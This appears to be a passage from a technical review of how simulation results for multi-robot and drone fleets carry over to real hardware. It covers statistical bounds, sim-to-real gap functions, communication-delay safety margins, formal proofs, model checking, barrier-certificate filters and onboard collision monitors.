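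The same approach bounds quantities such as the time a fleet needs. After 59 independent rollouts, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of all rollouts would take no longer than the longest one observed. The bounds depend only on the number of rollouts and the chosen confidence, so a fleet of 50 drones needs no more rollouts than a single drone.

They do assume that the rollouts are independent and that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, including its randomness. Vincent and his co-authors acknowledge that the second assumption never quite holds, and they add an allowance for the gap. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most *α*, the bound rises by *α*:

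real failure rate ≤ bound from simulation + *α*

For example, 10,000 rollouts without a failure give a bound of 0.03 per cent. With *α* at 5 percentage points, the bound becomes 5.03 per cent, and more simulation cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

Choosing *α* is therefore the difficult part. Vincent and colleagues suggest using past experience or comparing simulated runs with real ones. In the Cambridge trials, *α* would have been about 26 percentage points, the difference in failure rate between the training simulator and the robots with direct radio. But that comparison needs real runs of the same program, which already give a direct bound on its real failure rate. Using *α* saves real trials only if a team can reuse a value from earlier programs. That may be unreliable, because the gap in the e-puck comparison depended strongly on the kind of program.

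The team tested the bounds in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using one setting of the random starting position to represent the simulator and other settings to represent reality. The bounds held with the stated confidence whenever the shift was no larger than *α*. These results support the mathematics but don't show how large *α* is for physical vehicles.

Vincent and his colleagues also show that choosing the best of several programs weakens the bound. Suppose a team simulates 20 equally good programs and picks the one with the lowest bound. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, but the chance that all 20 hold is only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, and the lowest bound is the most likely to be too low. To be 95 per cent confident in the chosen program's bound, the team needs about 99.7 per cent confidence in each of the 20. If the chosen program had 100 failure-free rollouts, its bound then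 rises from 3 per cent to 5.8 per cent. A team that tries many waiting times or spacings in a simulator and keeps the best needs the same correction.

### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

Real and simulated runs can also contribute to one estimate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by repeating a small number of real trials in simulation with the same objects and starting positions. Their estimate is

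real success rate ≈ average over many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose 1,000 simulated runs succeed 90 per cent of the time. In 50 paired trials, the real robot succeeds in 80 per cent and its simulated copy in 88 per cent. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 90 per cent gives an estimated real success rate of 82 per cent. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any finite number of trials, if the team picks the real trials at random from the same set of situations as the simulated runs.

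How much the simulator helps depends on how well it predicts the outcome of individual trials. Suppose the real and simulated robots both succeed 80 per cent of the time, but their failures are unrelated. The average difference is zero, yet the two disagree in 32 per cent of the pairs. The variance of the differences is then 0.32, twice the variance of the real results (0.16), so the paired estimate is less precise than one based on the real results alone.

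In tests on robot arms handling objects, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent. Badithela and colleagues also show a case in which the gap was too large for simulation to help. For a fleet, a team can copy the starting positions and tasks into the simulator, but not the gusts or radio fades of a particular run. If those decide which runs fail, the paired simulated and real runs will often disagree.

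### Measuring the error of a single step

A failure rate does not tell a designer how much error the controller has to tolerate. A simulation-gap function does, by limiting how far the vehicle can be from its predicted position after one short time step. Let *x* be the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading, and *u* the command. A simple model predicts the next state *f*(*x*, *u*), and the system being modelled moves to *f̂*(*x*, *u*). The gap function *g* satisfies

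|*f̂*(*x*, *u*) − *f*(*x*, *u*)| ≤ *g*(*x*, *u*)

for each component of the state. The designer treats the gap as a disturbance, and looks for a controller that works wherever the vehicle lands within *g* of the prediction.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap on physical robots. They used the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. They modelled both kinds of robot as a unicycle, a point that drives forward and turns. For each sample, they sent the robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its movement over one step with the model's. A step lasted 0.033 seconds on the Robotarium and 0.1 seconds on the quadruped. The estimated gap is a single number, the largest error in the samples.

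The confidence in this estimate comes from the formula for failure-free runs, where a failure is an error larger than the estimate. With 600 samples on the Robotarium, a new error stays below the estimate with at least 99.5 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 samples on the quadruped, that probability is at least 97 per cent, at the same confidence. The team collected 2,400 samples in all on the Robotarium, and the estimate from the first 600 was above the 99.5th percentile of the full set.

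The Robotarium's gap was 0.198, which combines position error in metres with heading error in radians. The robots move less than 7 millimetres in one step at their top speed of 0.2 metres per second, so most of the 0.198 is probably heading error, up to about 11 degrees. A designer who needs to know how close two robots can come would have to measure position and heading separately.

Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every simulation step and searched for controllers that still worked. The Robotarium controller had to steer a robot to one of three goals among ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots. It passed 300 random scenarios, which supports a success rate of at least 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. However, the team had tried at least ten sets of controllers, and the correction for choosing among programs could lower the confidence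 to 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). A larger check with 20,000 simulated scenarios agreed with the original result.

On hardware, the Robotarium controller succeeded in all 40 runs and the quadruped controller in all 10. By themselves, these results are consistent with failure rates of up to 7 and 26 per cent, respectively. The Robotarium also has its own safety filter, which may have prevented some collisions.

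The 99.5 per cent also applies to a single step, while a run could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a larger error, 63 per cent of 200-step runs would contain at least one. The simulation also drew a new disturbance at each step, so its errors mostly cancelled out, as the noise in the factory robots' simulator may have done. Over 200 steps, random errors of 1 millimetre to the left or right typically add up to about 14 millimetres, whereas a robot that drifts 1 millimetre to the left at each step ends up 200 millimetres off.

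### A gap that depends on where the vehicle is

A single number has to cover the worst case everywhere, even if the model is accurate at low speed and poor only in fast turns. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, let the gap vary with state and command. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a distance *ε* of one.
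2. From each sample, run the simple model and a detailed simulator for one step with every command.
3. Find the lowest curve of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the measured differences.
4. Add a margin for the states between the samples, equal to *ε* times the fastest rate at which the difference and the curve can change.

Denser sampling shrinks the margin. For a simulated pendulum, reducing *ε* from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest gap in angular velocity from 0.20 to 0.056 radians per second. But at 100 values per quantity, a pendulum with two quantities needs 10,000 sampled states, and two vehicles, each with a two-dimensional position and a heading, need 100⁶, or a trillion. A team would therefore have to measure one vehicle at a time, which works only if the vehicles don't affect each other's motion. Drones do affect each other when one flies through the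 air pushed down by another.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the polynomial with a neural network so that the designer doesn't have to guess the curve's form. They tested it on a simulated robot with mecanum wheels, which can drive in any direction. The model just multiplies speed by time, and Gazebo stands in for the real robot. A controller designed for the model alone drove the Gazebo robot into an obstacle. After they added the gap function and redesigned the controller, the robot reached its target without touching anything.

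The network's largest predicted gap along one axis was 0.11 metres. With the published constants, the margin for states between the samples adds almost 0.20 metres, making the full bound about 0.31 metres, while the robot travels at most 0.30 metres along that axis in one step. Most of the bound comes from the limit the designers chose for how steeply the network may change. A smaller limit or denser samples would tighten it. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half.

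Both methods assume that the detailed simulator always gives the same result from the same state. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) added random noise to a Gazebo simulation and started a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, 1,000 times from the same place. With the controller from the 2024 method, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their new method runs the simulator 1,000 times for each sample and command, and bounds the difference between the model and the average result. A controller designed with this bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which bounds the collision rate from that starting point at 0.3 per cent.

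The accompanying guarantee, which holds with a probability of 95.95 per cent, is weaker than the test result because it covers only the average path. If the average path passes 10 centimetres from a wall and single runs stray by 20 centimetres, the guarantee holds even though some runs hit the wall. The bound is also very loose, allowing a position error of 0.112 metres in each 0.01-second step, when the robot can drive at most 0.01 metres. No controller could keep the robot clear of obstacles if errors of that size pushed it the wrong way at every step, so the runs must have been collision-free largely because the simulator's actual errors were smaller.

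The neural and stochastic versions both measure the distance from a simple model to Gazebo or PyBullet, and neither paper includes a physical robot. To cover the vehicle, a team has to add a second gap:

error of the model on the vehicle ≤ gap from model to simulator + gap from simulator to vehicle

A team can measure the last term only on the vehicle. It could also skip the simulator and measure the whole error on the vehicle, as Akella et al. did, but then it could collect only hundreds of samples rather than millions.

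For a team of vehicles, the state *x* also omits each vehicle's stored copy of its neighbours' positions, though it contains the actual positions. A controller can withstand every disturbance within *g* and still steer into a teammate because a late message left that copy out of date. To cover this, the state would have to include the stored copies.

### From step errors to lost reward

Designers often want to know how much of its simulated score a learned policy will lose on real vehicles. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on this loss for IDEA, the method that corrects each move and starts the vehicles together. Let *V*(*s*) be a policy's expected total reward from state *s* onwards, with later steps weighted by *γ* as in SPiDR. Suppose the real and simulated states differ by at most *ε* on average after any step, and *V* in the simulator changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between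 states.

The immediate reward is the same in both settings, so the difference in value comes only from the next state *s′*:

*V*_real(*s*) − *V*_sim(*s*) = *γ* × (real average of *V*_real(*s′*) − simulated average of *V*_sim(*s′*))

Adding and subtracting the real average of *V*_sim(*s′*) splits the bracket into two parts:

- The real average of *V*_real(*s′*) − *V*_sim(*s′*) compares the two values at the same states. It is at most *D*, the largest difference at any state.
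- The real average of *V*_sim(*s′*) minus its simulated average compares one value at slightly different states. It is at most *Lε*.

Therefore *D* ≤ *γD* + *γLε*, and solving for *D* gives

*D* ≤ *γLε* / (1 − *γ*)

With *γ* = 0.99, *L* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99 reward units. An error of 0.01 at each step can therefore reduce the reward by almost one unit over time.

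This limit is useful for comparing methods. If both vehicles move 0.2 metres ahead, their errors add up. With the same *γ* and *L*, the errors measured on the real vehicles then give a limit of about 1.2 units for IDEA and 11 to 13 for the comparison methods.

The loss in reward does not show whether two vehicles collide. In IDEA's reward, a failure costs 5 units. Counting only that penalty, a loss of 0.99 units would allow an extra collision at the start of one run in five. A collision at step 100 is discounted to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the full penalty, so the same loss would allow one in more than half of all runs.

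Setting *L* = 1 is also optimistic near a collision. If the value drops by 5 units over the last centimetre before contact, *L* is 500 per metre, and with *ε* at one centimetre the limit becomes 495 units. That is far more than the policy can lose in any run, so the limit is uninformative in the situations that matter most for safety.

### How much extra distance vehicles need

Collisions depend on distance, so a safety limit should be in metres. Suppose two vehicles approach each other, and each works from position reports that are slightly wrong and slightly old. If every position can be off by *e*, the vehicles may be 2*e* closer than they appear. If the reports are *T* seconds old and the gap between the vehicles shrinks at a speed *v*, they are up to *vT* closer again. The extra distance they need is

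margin = 2*e* + *vT*

At a closing speed of 3 metres per second and a position error of 5 centimetres, the margin is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 metres for information 50 ms old, and 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 metres for information 200 ms old. This margin is added to the vehicles' size and the distance they need to brake or turn. The age *T* runs from when the sensor measures the position until the vehicle acts on it, so it includes computation, radio delay and any wait for the next timer.

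In *How Far Two UAVs Should Be subject to Communication Uncertainties*, Quan, Fu and Cai (2021) derive a similar margin for drones. They multiply the delay by the other drone's speed instead of the closing speed, because they assume that each drone knows its own current position. If two drones fly towards each other at 1.5 metres per second each, a 200 ms delay adds 0.30 metres rather than 0.60. The closing speed is the right choice when both positions are old, for example when one server sends every vehicle its position over Wi-Fi.

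Their formula also includes a term for lost messages, the other drone's speed times *θT*ₛ / (1 − *θ*), where *θ* is the share of messages lost and *T*ₛ is the time between messages. At 10 per cent loss and ten messages a second, this adds an average delay of 11 ms, or less than 2 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second. But if losses are independent, three messages in a row are lost about every two minutes, and the drone then needs another 45 centimetres.

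Quan and colleagues calculated the safety radius for a simulated drone with a radius of 5 metres and an approaching obstacle with a radius of 10 metres and a speed of 5 metres per second. Without errors or delay, this radius is 5.30 metres, slightly more than the drone's own radius because the drone cannot change speed instantly. With position errors of 3 metres for the drone and 1 metre for the obstacle, a delay of 1 second and 10 per cent loss, it grows to 14.30 metres. With position errors of 5 and 2 metres, a delay of 2 seconds and 20 per cent loss, it grows to 22.31 metres.

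In that last simulation, the drone failed to keep the planned distance between its estimated position and the obstacle's. The position errors changed so quickly that the obstacle could appear to approach at up to 16 metres per second, while the drone could fly at only 10. A larger margin does not help when the obstacle appears to approach faster than the drone can fly.

Vehicles can also shrink the margin by predicting where their neighbours are now. In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2024) simulated collision avoidance and found that a learned controller became much less safe when its training ignored delays. They gave each robot a predictor that estimates a neighbour's current state from its last message and that message's age. They trained the predictor and the controller in turns, because changing how the robots steer also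 changes what the predictor has to learn. This made the team significantly safer in simulation, but they did not test it on physical robots.

The simplest prediction assumes that each vehicle keeps its last reported speed and direction. If no vehicle can accelerate at more than *a*, the prediction is wrong by at most ½*aT*², so two vehicles need a margin of 2*e* + *aT*². The table compares the two margins for a closing speed of 3 metres per second, a position error of 5 centimetres and accelerations of up to 3 metres per second squared, assuming exact reported speeds.

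| Age of the information | Margin without prediction | Margin with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.25 m | 0.11 m |
| 100 ms | 0.40 m | 0.13 m |
| 200 ms | 0.70 m | 0.22 m |
| 1 s | 3.10 m | 3.10 m |

Prediction removes most of the extra distance when messages are slightly late, but none of it when they are a second or more late, because a neighbour may have turned round by then.

The margin is only as reliable as the values in it, so a team has to measure *e* and *T* on the vehicles. The age is harder to bound. With 95 per cent confidence, the longest age in 59 independent measurements covers at least 95 per cent of messages, but at ten messages a second, the other 5 per cent could mean one older message every two seconds. To cover all but one message in a million with the same confidence, the team would need about three million independent measurements, or 83 hours of messages on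 one link. Real delays come in bursts, so consecutive measurements aren't independent and the team would have to record for longer.

Vehicles can avoid having to know the longest possible age by adjusting their speed to the current one. If every message carries the time of measurement and the clocks agree, a vehicle can calculate the closing speed that its margin allows:

*v* = (margin − 2*e*) / *T*

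With a margin of 0.25 metres and position errors of 5 centimetres, the vehicles may approach each other at up to 3 m/s when the information is 50 ms old, 0.75 m/s when it is 200 ms old, and 0.15 m/s when it is one second old.

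## Proofs about the program and safety checks on board

A safety margin protects vehicles only if the program that steers them always keeps to it, and tests cover only some situations. Researchers can instead prove that a coordination program keeps vehicles apart in every state it can reach, under stated assumptions about controllers, timing and messages. Hardware tests then only have to check these assumptions, many of which concern one vehicle at a time. If an assumption might fail in operation, the vehicle can carry a runtime monitor, a program that checks a safety condition and overrides the main program if needed.

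### A condition that every round preserves

Ghosh and colleagues prove the safety of Koord programs with inductive invariants. An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. They show that the invariant holds at the start, and that if it holds at the beginning of a round, it holds through the end of that round. By induction, it then holds for any number of rounds.

Each Koord round consists of a program step and a period of movement, so the proof has a part for each. The part about the program is the same for every type of vehicle, but the part about movement depends on the vehicle and its controller.

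Suppose the drones running LineForm must stay inside a box. The invariant is that every drone's position, and every position in the shared list, lies inside it. The program gives each drone a target halfway between its neighbours' shared positions. The midpoint of two points in a box is also in the box, so every target is safe. The rest of the proof must show that a drone doesn't leave the box on its way to its target.

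The team's tool, the Koord Prover, turns the program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. At first the solver found a counterexample because the formulas did not limit where a drone could go during a round. The team then added the assumption that the controller keeps a drone inside the box for the whole round if its position and target are both inside the box. With this assumption, the solver completed the proof.

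The drones can execute their steps in any order within a round, and 15 drones have about 1.3 trillion possible orders (15!). Ghosh and colleagues avoid checking them all by proving that each drone's step preserves the invariant by itself, so any sequence of steps preserves it too. The proof for 15 drones took about a minute.

To check the controller assumption, they used DryVR, a tool that estimates a vehicle's reachable set, all the positions it could occupy within a given time. DryVR runs simulations from sample starting points and learns from them how much a small change in the starting point alters the path. With one set of controller gains, the drone overshot its target and left the box, but with other gains it stayed inside.

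This check used a simulated drone, and DryVR's guarantee is only probabilistic, so a physical drone with a heavier battery might still overshoot. But the proof makes the remaining hardware test much smaller, because flying one drone to targets near the edge of the box is enough to measure the overshoot.

The assumption also leaves out speed. A drone flying outwards at 2 metres per second, 10 centimetres from the edge, needs 40 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it leaves the box wherever its target is. The assumption can hold only if the controller keeps drones slow near the edge, or if the box in the proof is smaller than the real one.

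### How far apart the delivery routes must be

The proof for Task, in which vehicles visit points without colliding, uses three distances. No two vehicles may come closer than *ε*. Each vehicle stays within *β* of the path it has shared. The program accepts a new path only if it is at least *ρ* from every other shared path. Two vehicles are then always at least *ρ* − 2*β* apart, so the program is safe if

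*ρ* ≥ *ε* + 2*β*

For example, if vehicles must stay 0.5 metres apart and each can stray up to *β* = 0.2 metres from its path, the paths must be at least 0.9 metres apart. The difference between simulated and real motion affects this proof only through *β*, which a team can measure by driving one vehicle of each type along test paths.

The proof took about half a minute for ten robots, but it used a list of only four points to visit so that the analysis would finish. It also assumes that the function comparing two paths is correct, and Ghosh and colleagues leave checking that function's code outside the scope of the paper. An error in that code could let two vehicles take crossing routes even though the proof succeeded.

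The proof does not cover the cars in CyPhyHouse's trials, because the simulated car may stray further than *β* when it has to reverse round a sharp corner. To cover them, the team could raise *β*, which spaces the routes further apart, or plan paths without such corners.

The proof also relies on Koord's round model, in which every robot has the current routes when a round begins, so better path-following cannot make up for a lost message.

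### Proofs that assume different timing

*StarL* has no common rounds, and its proofs separate safety from progress. At the junction in its main example, a vehicle asks for exclusive access to every zone on its route, waits until it has them all, and releases each zone after crossing it. The proof rests on two facts:

- No two vehicles ever have access to the same zone.
- The zones that a moving vehicle has yet to cross are always among those it has access to.

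Two moving vehicles are therefore never in the same zone. The researchers used PVS, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check this argument for any number of vehicles.

Message delays don't affect this result. They affect only progress, the guarantee that every vehicle eventually gets through. Progress requires messages to arrive and vehicles to release their zones within some time limit. A late message at the junction therefore makes vehicles wait, whereas in Koord it can invalidate the safety proof. However, the Java code on the robots is not generated from the PVS model, so it could contain mistakes that the proof does not cover.

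Desai, Saha and colleagues (2017), in *DRONA*, address clocks that disagree slightly. Their robots plan asynchronously but carry out their plans in steps of equal length. If two clocks differ by at most *β* (here a time, not a distance) and each step lasts *τ*, the robots' step counts differ by at most

Δ = ⌈*β* / *τ*⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a step lasts one second and the clocks agree to within 3 milliseconds. Then Δ is 1, and if robot A plans to be in a cell at step 5, robot B must keep out of it at steps 4, 5 and 6. Any disagreement up to a full second would keep robot B out for the same three steps.

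The planner is therefore safe against clock errors but not against slow motors. Desai and colleagues assume that every move takes exactly one step and that the manufacturer's control software is correct. A robot that takes three seconds to leave a cell may still be there when another arrives. The table compares how lateness affects the three systems.

| System | Timing that the safety proof assumes | If a message is late | If a vehicle moves slowly |
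|---|---|---|---|
| Koord | Common rounds, with all messages delivered within the round | A robot may act on an old route, and the proof no longer applies | Others wait for its path to clear |
| StarL | None | Others wait | Others wait |
| Drona | Clocks that agree within a bound, and moves of equal length | A robot waits until it has every other robot's plan | It may block a cell that another is entering, and the proof no longer applies |

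Desai and colleagues used a model checker to explore the possible orders of events in the messages between planners. In a few seconds, it found a fault in which a robot planned its route from an old copy of a teammate's route, which caused a collision. Two hours of random simulation had not reproduced the fault.

In ten hours, the model checker explored every sequence of up to 100 steps for eight robots on a 16 by 16 grid. On a 32 by 32 grid it reached 78 steps. It could miss a fault that appears only in a longer sequence, whereas Koord's proof by induction covers any number of rounds.

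### A collision that some simulation runs miss

*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) compared a model checker with repeated simulation. Five robots, each 0.4 metres square, had to cross a floor on intersecting paths. Each robot scanned for obstacles with a lidar, stopped if something blocked its way, and looked for another route if it waited too long.

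The team wrote the system twice, once as ROS 2 code and once as a model in Timed Rebeca, a language for programs that exchange timed messages. In the model, a robot jumps between cells 0.255 metres wide or turns in steps of 45 degrees, and its speed determines how long each action takes. The cells are small enough that robots colliding between two cells also overlap in one of the modelled positions.

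The team ran the model checker once on each of six configurations and the ROS 2 simulation five times. The number of states is the number of different situations the model checker examined before it finished or found a collision.

| Robot speeds | Time between scans | Model checker | States | Simulation runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 m/s | 100 ms | Safe | 19,264 | 0 of 5 |
| Four at 0.3 m/s, one at 0.7 m/s | 100 ms | Safe | 20,554 | 0 of 5 |
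| 0.4 to 0.9 m/s | 100 ms | Safe | 15,747 | 0 of 5 |
| All 0.9 m/s | 140 ms | Collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
| All 0.5 m/s | 100 ms | Collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 m/s | 140 ms | Collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

With all robots at 0.9 metres per second, two of the five simulation runs passed. If 40 per cent of runs pass, a developer who makes two runs has a 16 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If 60 per cent of runs pass with all robots at 0.5 metres per second, five runs would all succeed about 8 per cent of the time. The model checker finds such a collision every time and gives the sequence of events that leads to it.

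The collisions at 0.5 metres per second are surprising because that speed is well below the team's limit. Their rule is that a robot should take at least two scan periods to cross a cell, which allows up to 1.275 metres per second with a scan every 100 ms. Trinh and colleagues attribute the collisions to the robots having the same speed and the same waiting time, so that they tended to reach crossings together.

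The same explanation raises a concern about the safe configurations. The first row of the table is safe for robots moving at exactly 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 metres per second. If weak batteries slow some of them, their speeds may become nearly equal, and the model checker has not examined that case. The checker took half a second on the first configuration, so the team could check all 243 combinations of three speeds per robot in about two minutes.

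The paper treats the simulation as the real system, but the study used no physical robots. The team's own code generated the simulated lidar readings, and the messages did not cross a radio link. The researchers also adjusted the model until it behaved like the ROS 2 code in selected scenarios, so some of the agreement between the two comes from that adjustment. The results show that a model checker can predict what ROS 2 code does in simulation, but not how well it predicts what physical vehicles do.

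Problem size also limits model checking. The model checker examined 434,615 states with ten robots, but it ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes when paths were longer or there were more robots.

### A filter between the program and the wheels

Onboard checks can catch situations that the proof's assumptions exclude. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* describes a later version of Drona that adds an onboard system that ensures the assumptions made in testing still hold during operation. Other monitors check safety directly, for example by measuring the distance between vehicles.

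The Robotarium testbed uses this second kind of check. Researchers elsewhere write and simulate a program, then submit it over the internet to run on the testbed's robots. A faulty program could damage the robots, so a filter adjusts the program's commands before they reach the wheels.

The filter relies on barrier certificates, conditions that guarantee a system never leaves a safe region. For two robots whose centres are a distance *d* apart and must stay at least *D* apart, let

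*h* = *d*² − *D*²

The robots are safe as long as *h* is not negative. A common form of the condition limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how cautious the filter is. When the robots are far apart, *h* is large and they may approach each other quickly. As *h* shrinks, the allowed approach speed falls, and at *h* = 0 they may not get any closer. If the program's velocities satisfy the condition for every pair of robots, the filter does not change them. Otherwise it chooses the permitted velocities closest to the requested ones.

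For two robots driving straight at each other, the condition limits their closing speed *v* to

*v* ≤ *γ*(*d*² − *D*²) / (2*d*)

With *D* at 0.2 metres and *γ* at 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance between centres | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.08 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.045 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 |

If the program commands two robots to swap places along a straight line at 0.1 metres per second each, the filter on the testbed starts to slow them when they are about 48 centimetres apart. They never collide, but they would stay facing each other indefinitely. In a simulator that treats robots as points and has no filter, the same program can complete the swap in a few seconds.

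Less extreme cases produce detours and delays. These may leave a learned policy's teammates in positions that never occurred in training, as happened with the craft robots that trained in step. The filter prevents collisions but adds a difference between simulation and hardware. Developers can remove that difference by running the same filter in the simulator.

The filter also makes successful trials harder to interpret. If it often changes the program's commands, a run without collisions shows that the filter works but reveals little about the program. A team should therefore record how often the filter changed the commands and by how much.

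The guarantee assumes that the robots follow the chosen velocities immediately and that their measured positions are exact and current. If positions are old or inaccurate, *D* must be larger by the same margin that separates any two vehicles. Small wheeled robots can stop almost at once, so standing still is always a safe option for them. A fast drone takes longer to stop, so its filter must also allow for braking distance.

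### Eight drones that exchange reachable sets

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports an outdoor test of a runtime monitor on eight drones. Such tests are rare, as 8 per cent of the 330 recent swarm papers it surveys included outdoor experiments and 1 per cent used more than three drones.

Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, given its speed and the possible error in its satellite positioning. It broadcasts the box with the time it was calculated. When a drone receives another drone's box, it checks whether the two boxes overlap. If they do, the autopilot brakes and the drone hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

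The boxes overlap whenever a collision within the four seconds is possible, but also in many cases where none would occur. A drone flying diagonally at its top speed of 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in that time, so its box is about 28 metres on each side, although the drone only flies along the diagonal. Dividing the four seconds into shorter steps gives a tighter box but takes more computation.

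The drones ran the same software container in the simulator and in flight. The simulated drones also used real autopilot software, but their messages arrived without delay or loss. The team chose the four-second forecast and the half-second interval from these simulations. An earlier version of the method, in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), also assumed a reliable network.

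The computing problems outdoors were easy to fix. The team had allowed 5 ms for calculating a box, but the program took up to 16 ms on the drones' Raspberry Pi computers because it started another refinement whenever any time was left. After the team made it predict how long the next refinement would take, the longest calculation took 5.3 ms.

The radio was a bigger problem. Each drone used a small, low-power radio and received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. In one flight, messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to arrive on average. The longest delay was 0.97 seconds in the first phase of flights and 2.8 seconds in the second. Phillips and colleagues estimate that the onboard computer could check boxes from almost 4,000 drones, but expect the radio network to fail with far fewer.

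In a test of the monitor, the ground station ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height. According to the paper, the monitor detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. The paper also gives 140 as the total number of flights by individual drones, so the number of independent attempts is unclear.

Ordering the drones to meet at one point also makes the test easier for the monitor. Each drone is on course to collide with seven others, and a message from any one of them is enough to make it brake. If 40 per cent of messages are lost independently, a drone misses all seven messages in only 0.16 per cent of rounds. When only two drones meet, each depends on messages from the other and misses 40 per cent of them.

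### When a message is late or missing

Every box expires four seconds after it is calculated, and a drone discards any box that arrives after it has expired. A box that arrives shortly before then is valid but may be of little use. After a delay of 2.8 seconds, for example, only 1.2 seconds of the forecast remain, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop.

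The published algorithm runs its check only when a message arrives from a neighbouring drone. Without a message, the drone has nothing to compare and keeps flying as it would if the neighbour were safe. Phillips and colleagues note that the drone's safety is then uncertain at best.

Their remedy is to send enough messages before a possible collision. With 40 per cent loss, the chance that at least one of five messages gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. All five must arrive within the forecast time *T*. The fifth leaves four intervals after the first and takes *τ* seconds to arrive, so the interval between messages can be at most

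(*T* − *τ*) / 4

The paper's formula mistakenly adds the delay instead of subtracting it, so it permits longer intervals between messages when the radio is slower. The team's half-second interval satisfies the corrected formula for delays of up to two seconds, but not for the longest delay the team measured. The formula also leaves no time for braking. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and two seconds to stop, the interval would have to be 0.375 seconds or less, and sending messages more often could increase losses on a crowded channel.

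The drone could instead brake whenever it has not heard from a known neighbour for five intervals. This would catch a failed radio, but with independent losses of 40 per cent, each link would lose five messages in a row about every 80 seconds. A drone with seven neighbours would then brake needlessly about every 12 seconds. A speed limit based on the age of the information would disrupt the mission less.

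### Two boats in a Navy test

In July 2025, two autonomous boats collided during a US Navy test off California. Reuters reported that one boat stopped unexpectedly and that, while staff were trying to fix a software fault, the other struck its side and went over its deck.

The reporting does not establish whether anyone had simulated the boats together, whether such a simulation included a boat that stops without warning, or whether the boats ran the same code in simulation and in reality. The collision is therefore not evidence of a simulation-to-reality gap of any particular size. The reporting also does not establish what information the boats exchanged.

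A monitor like the drones' would easily handle a stopped boat that kept transmitting. The stopped boat would broadcast a small box around its position, and the approaching boat's box would overlap it. If the fault also disabled the stopped boat's radio, a monitor that checks only incoming messages would give no warning, and the approaching boat would have to detect the stopped boat with its own sensors.
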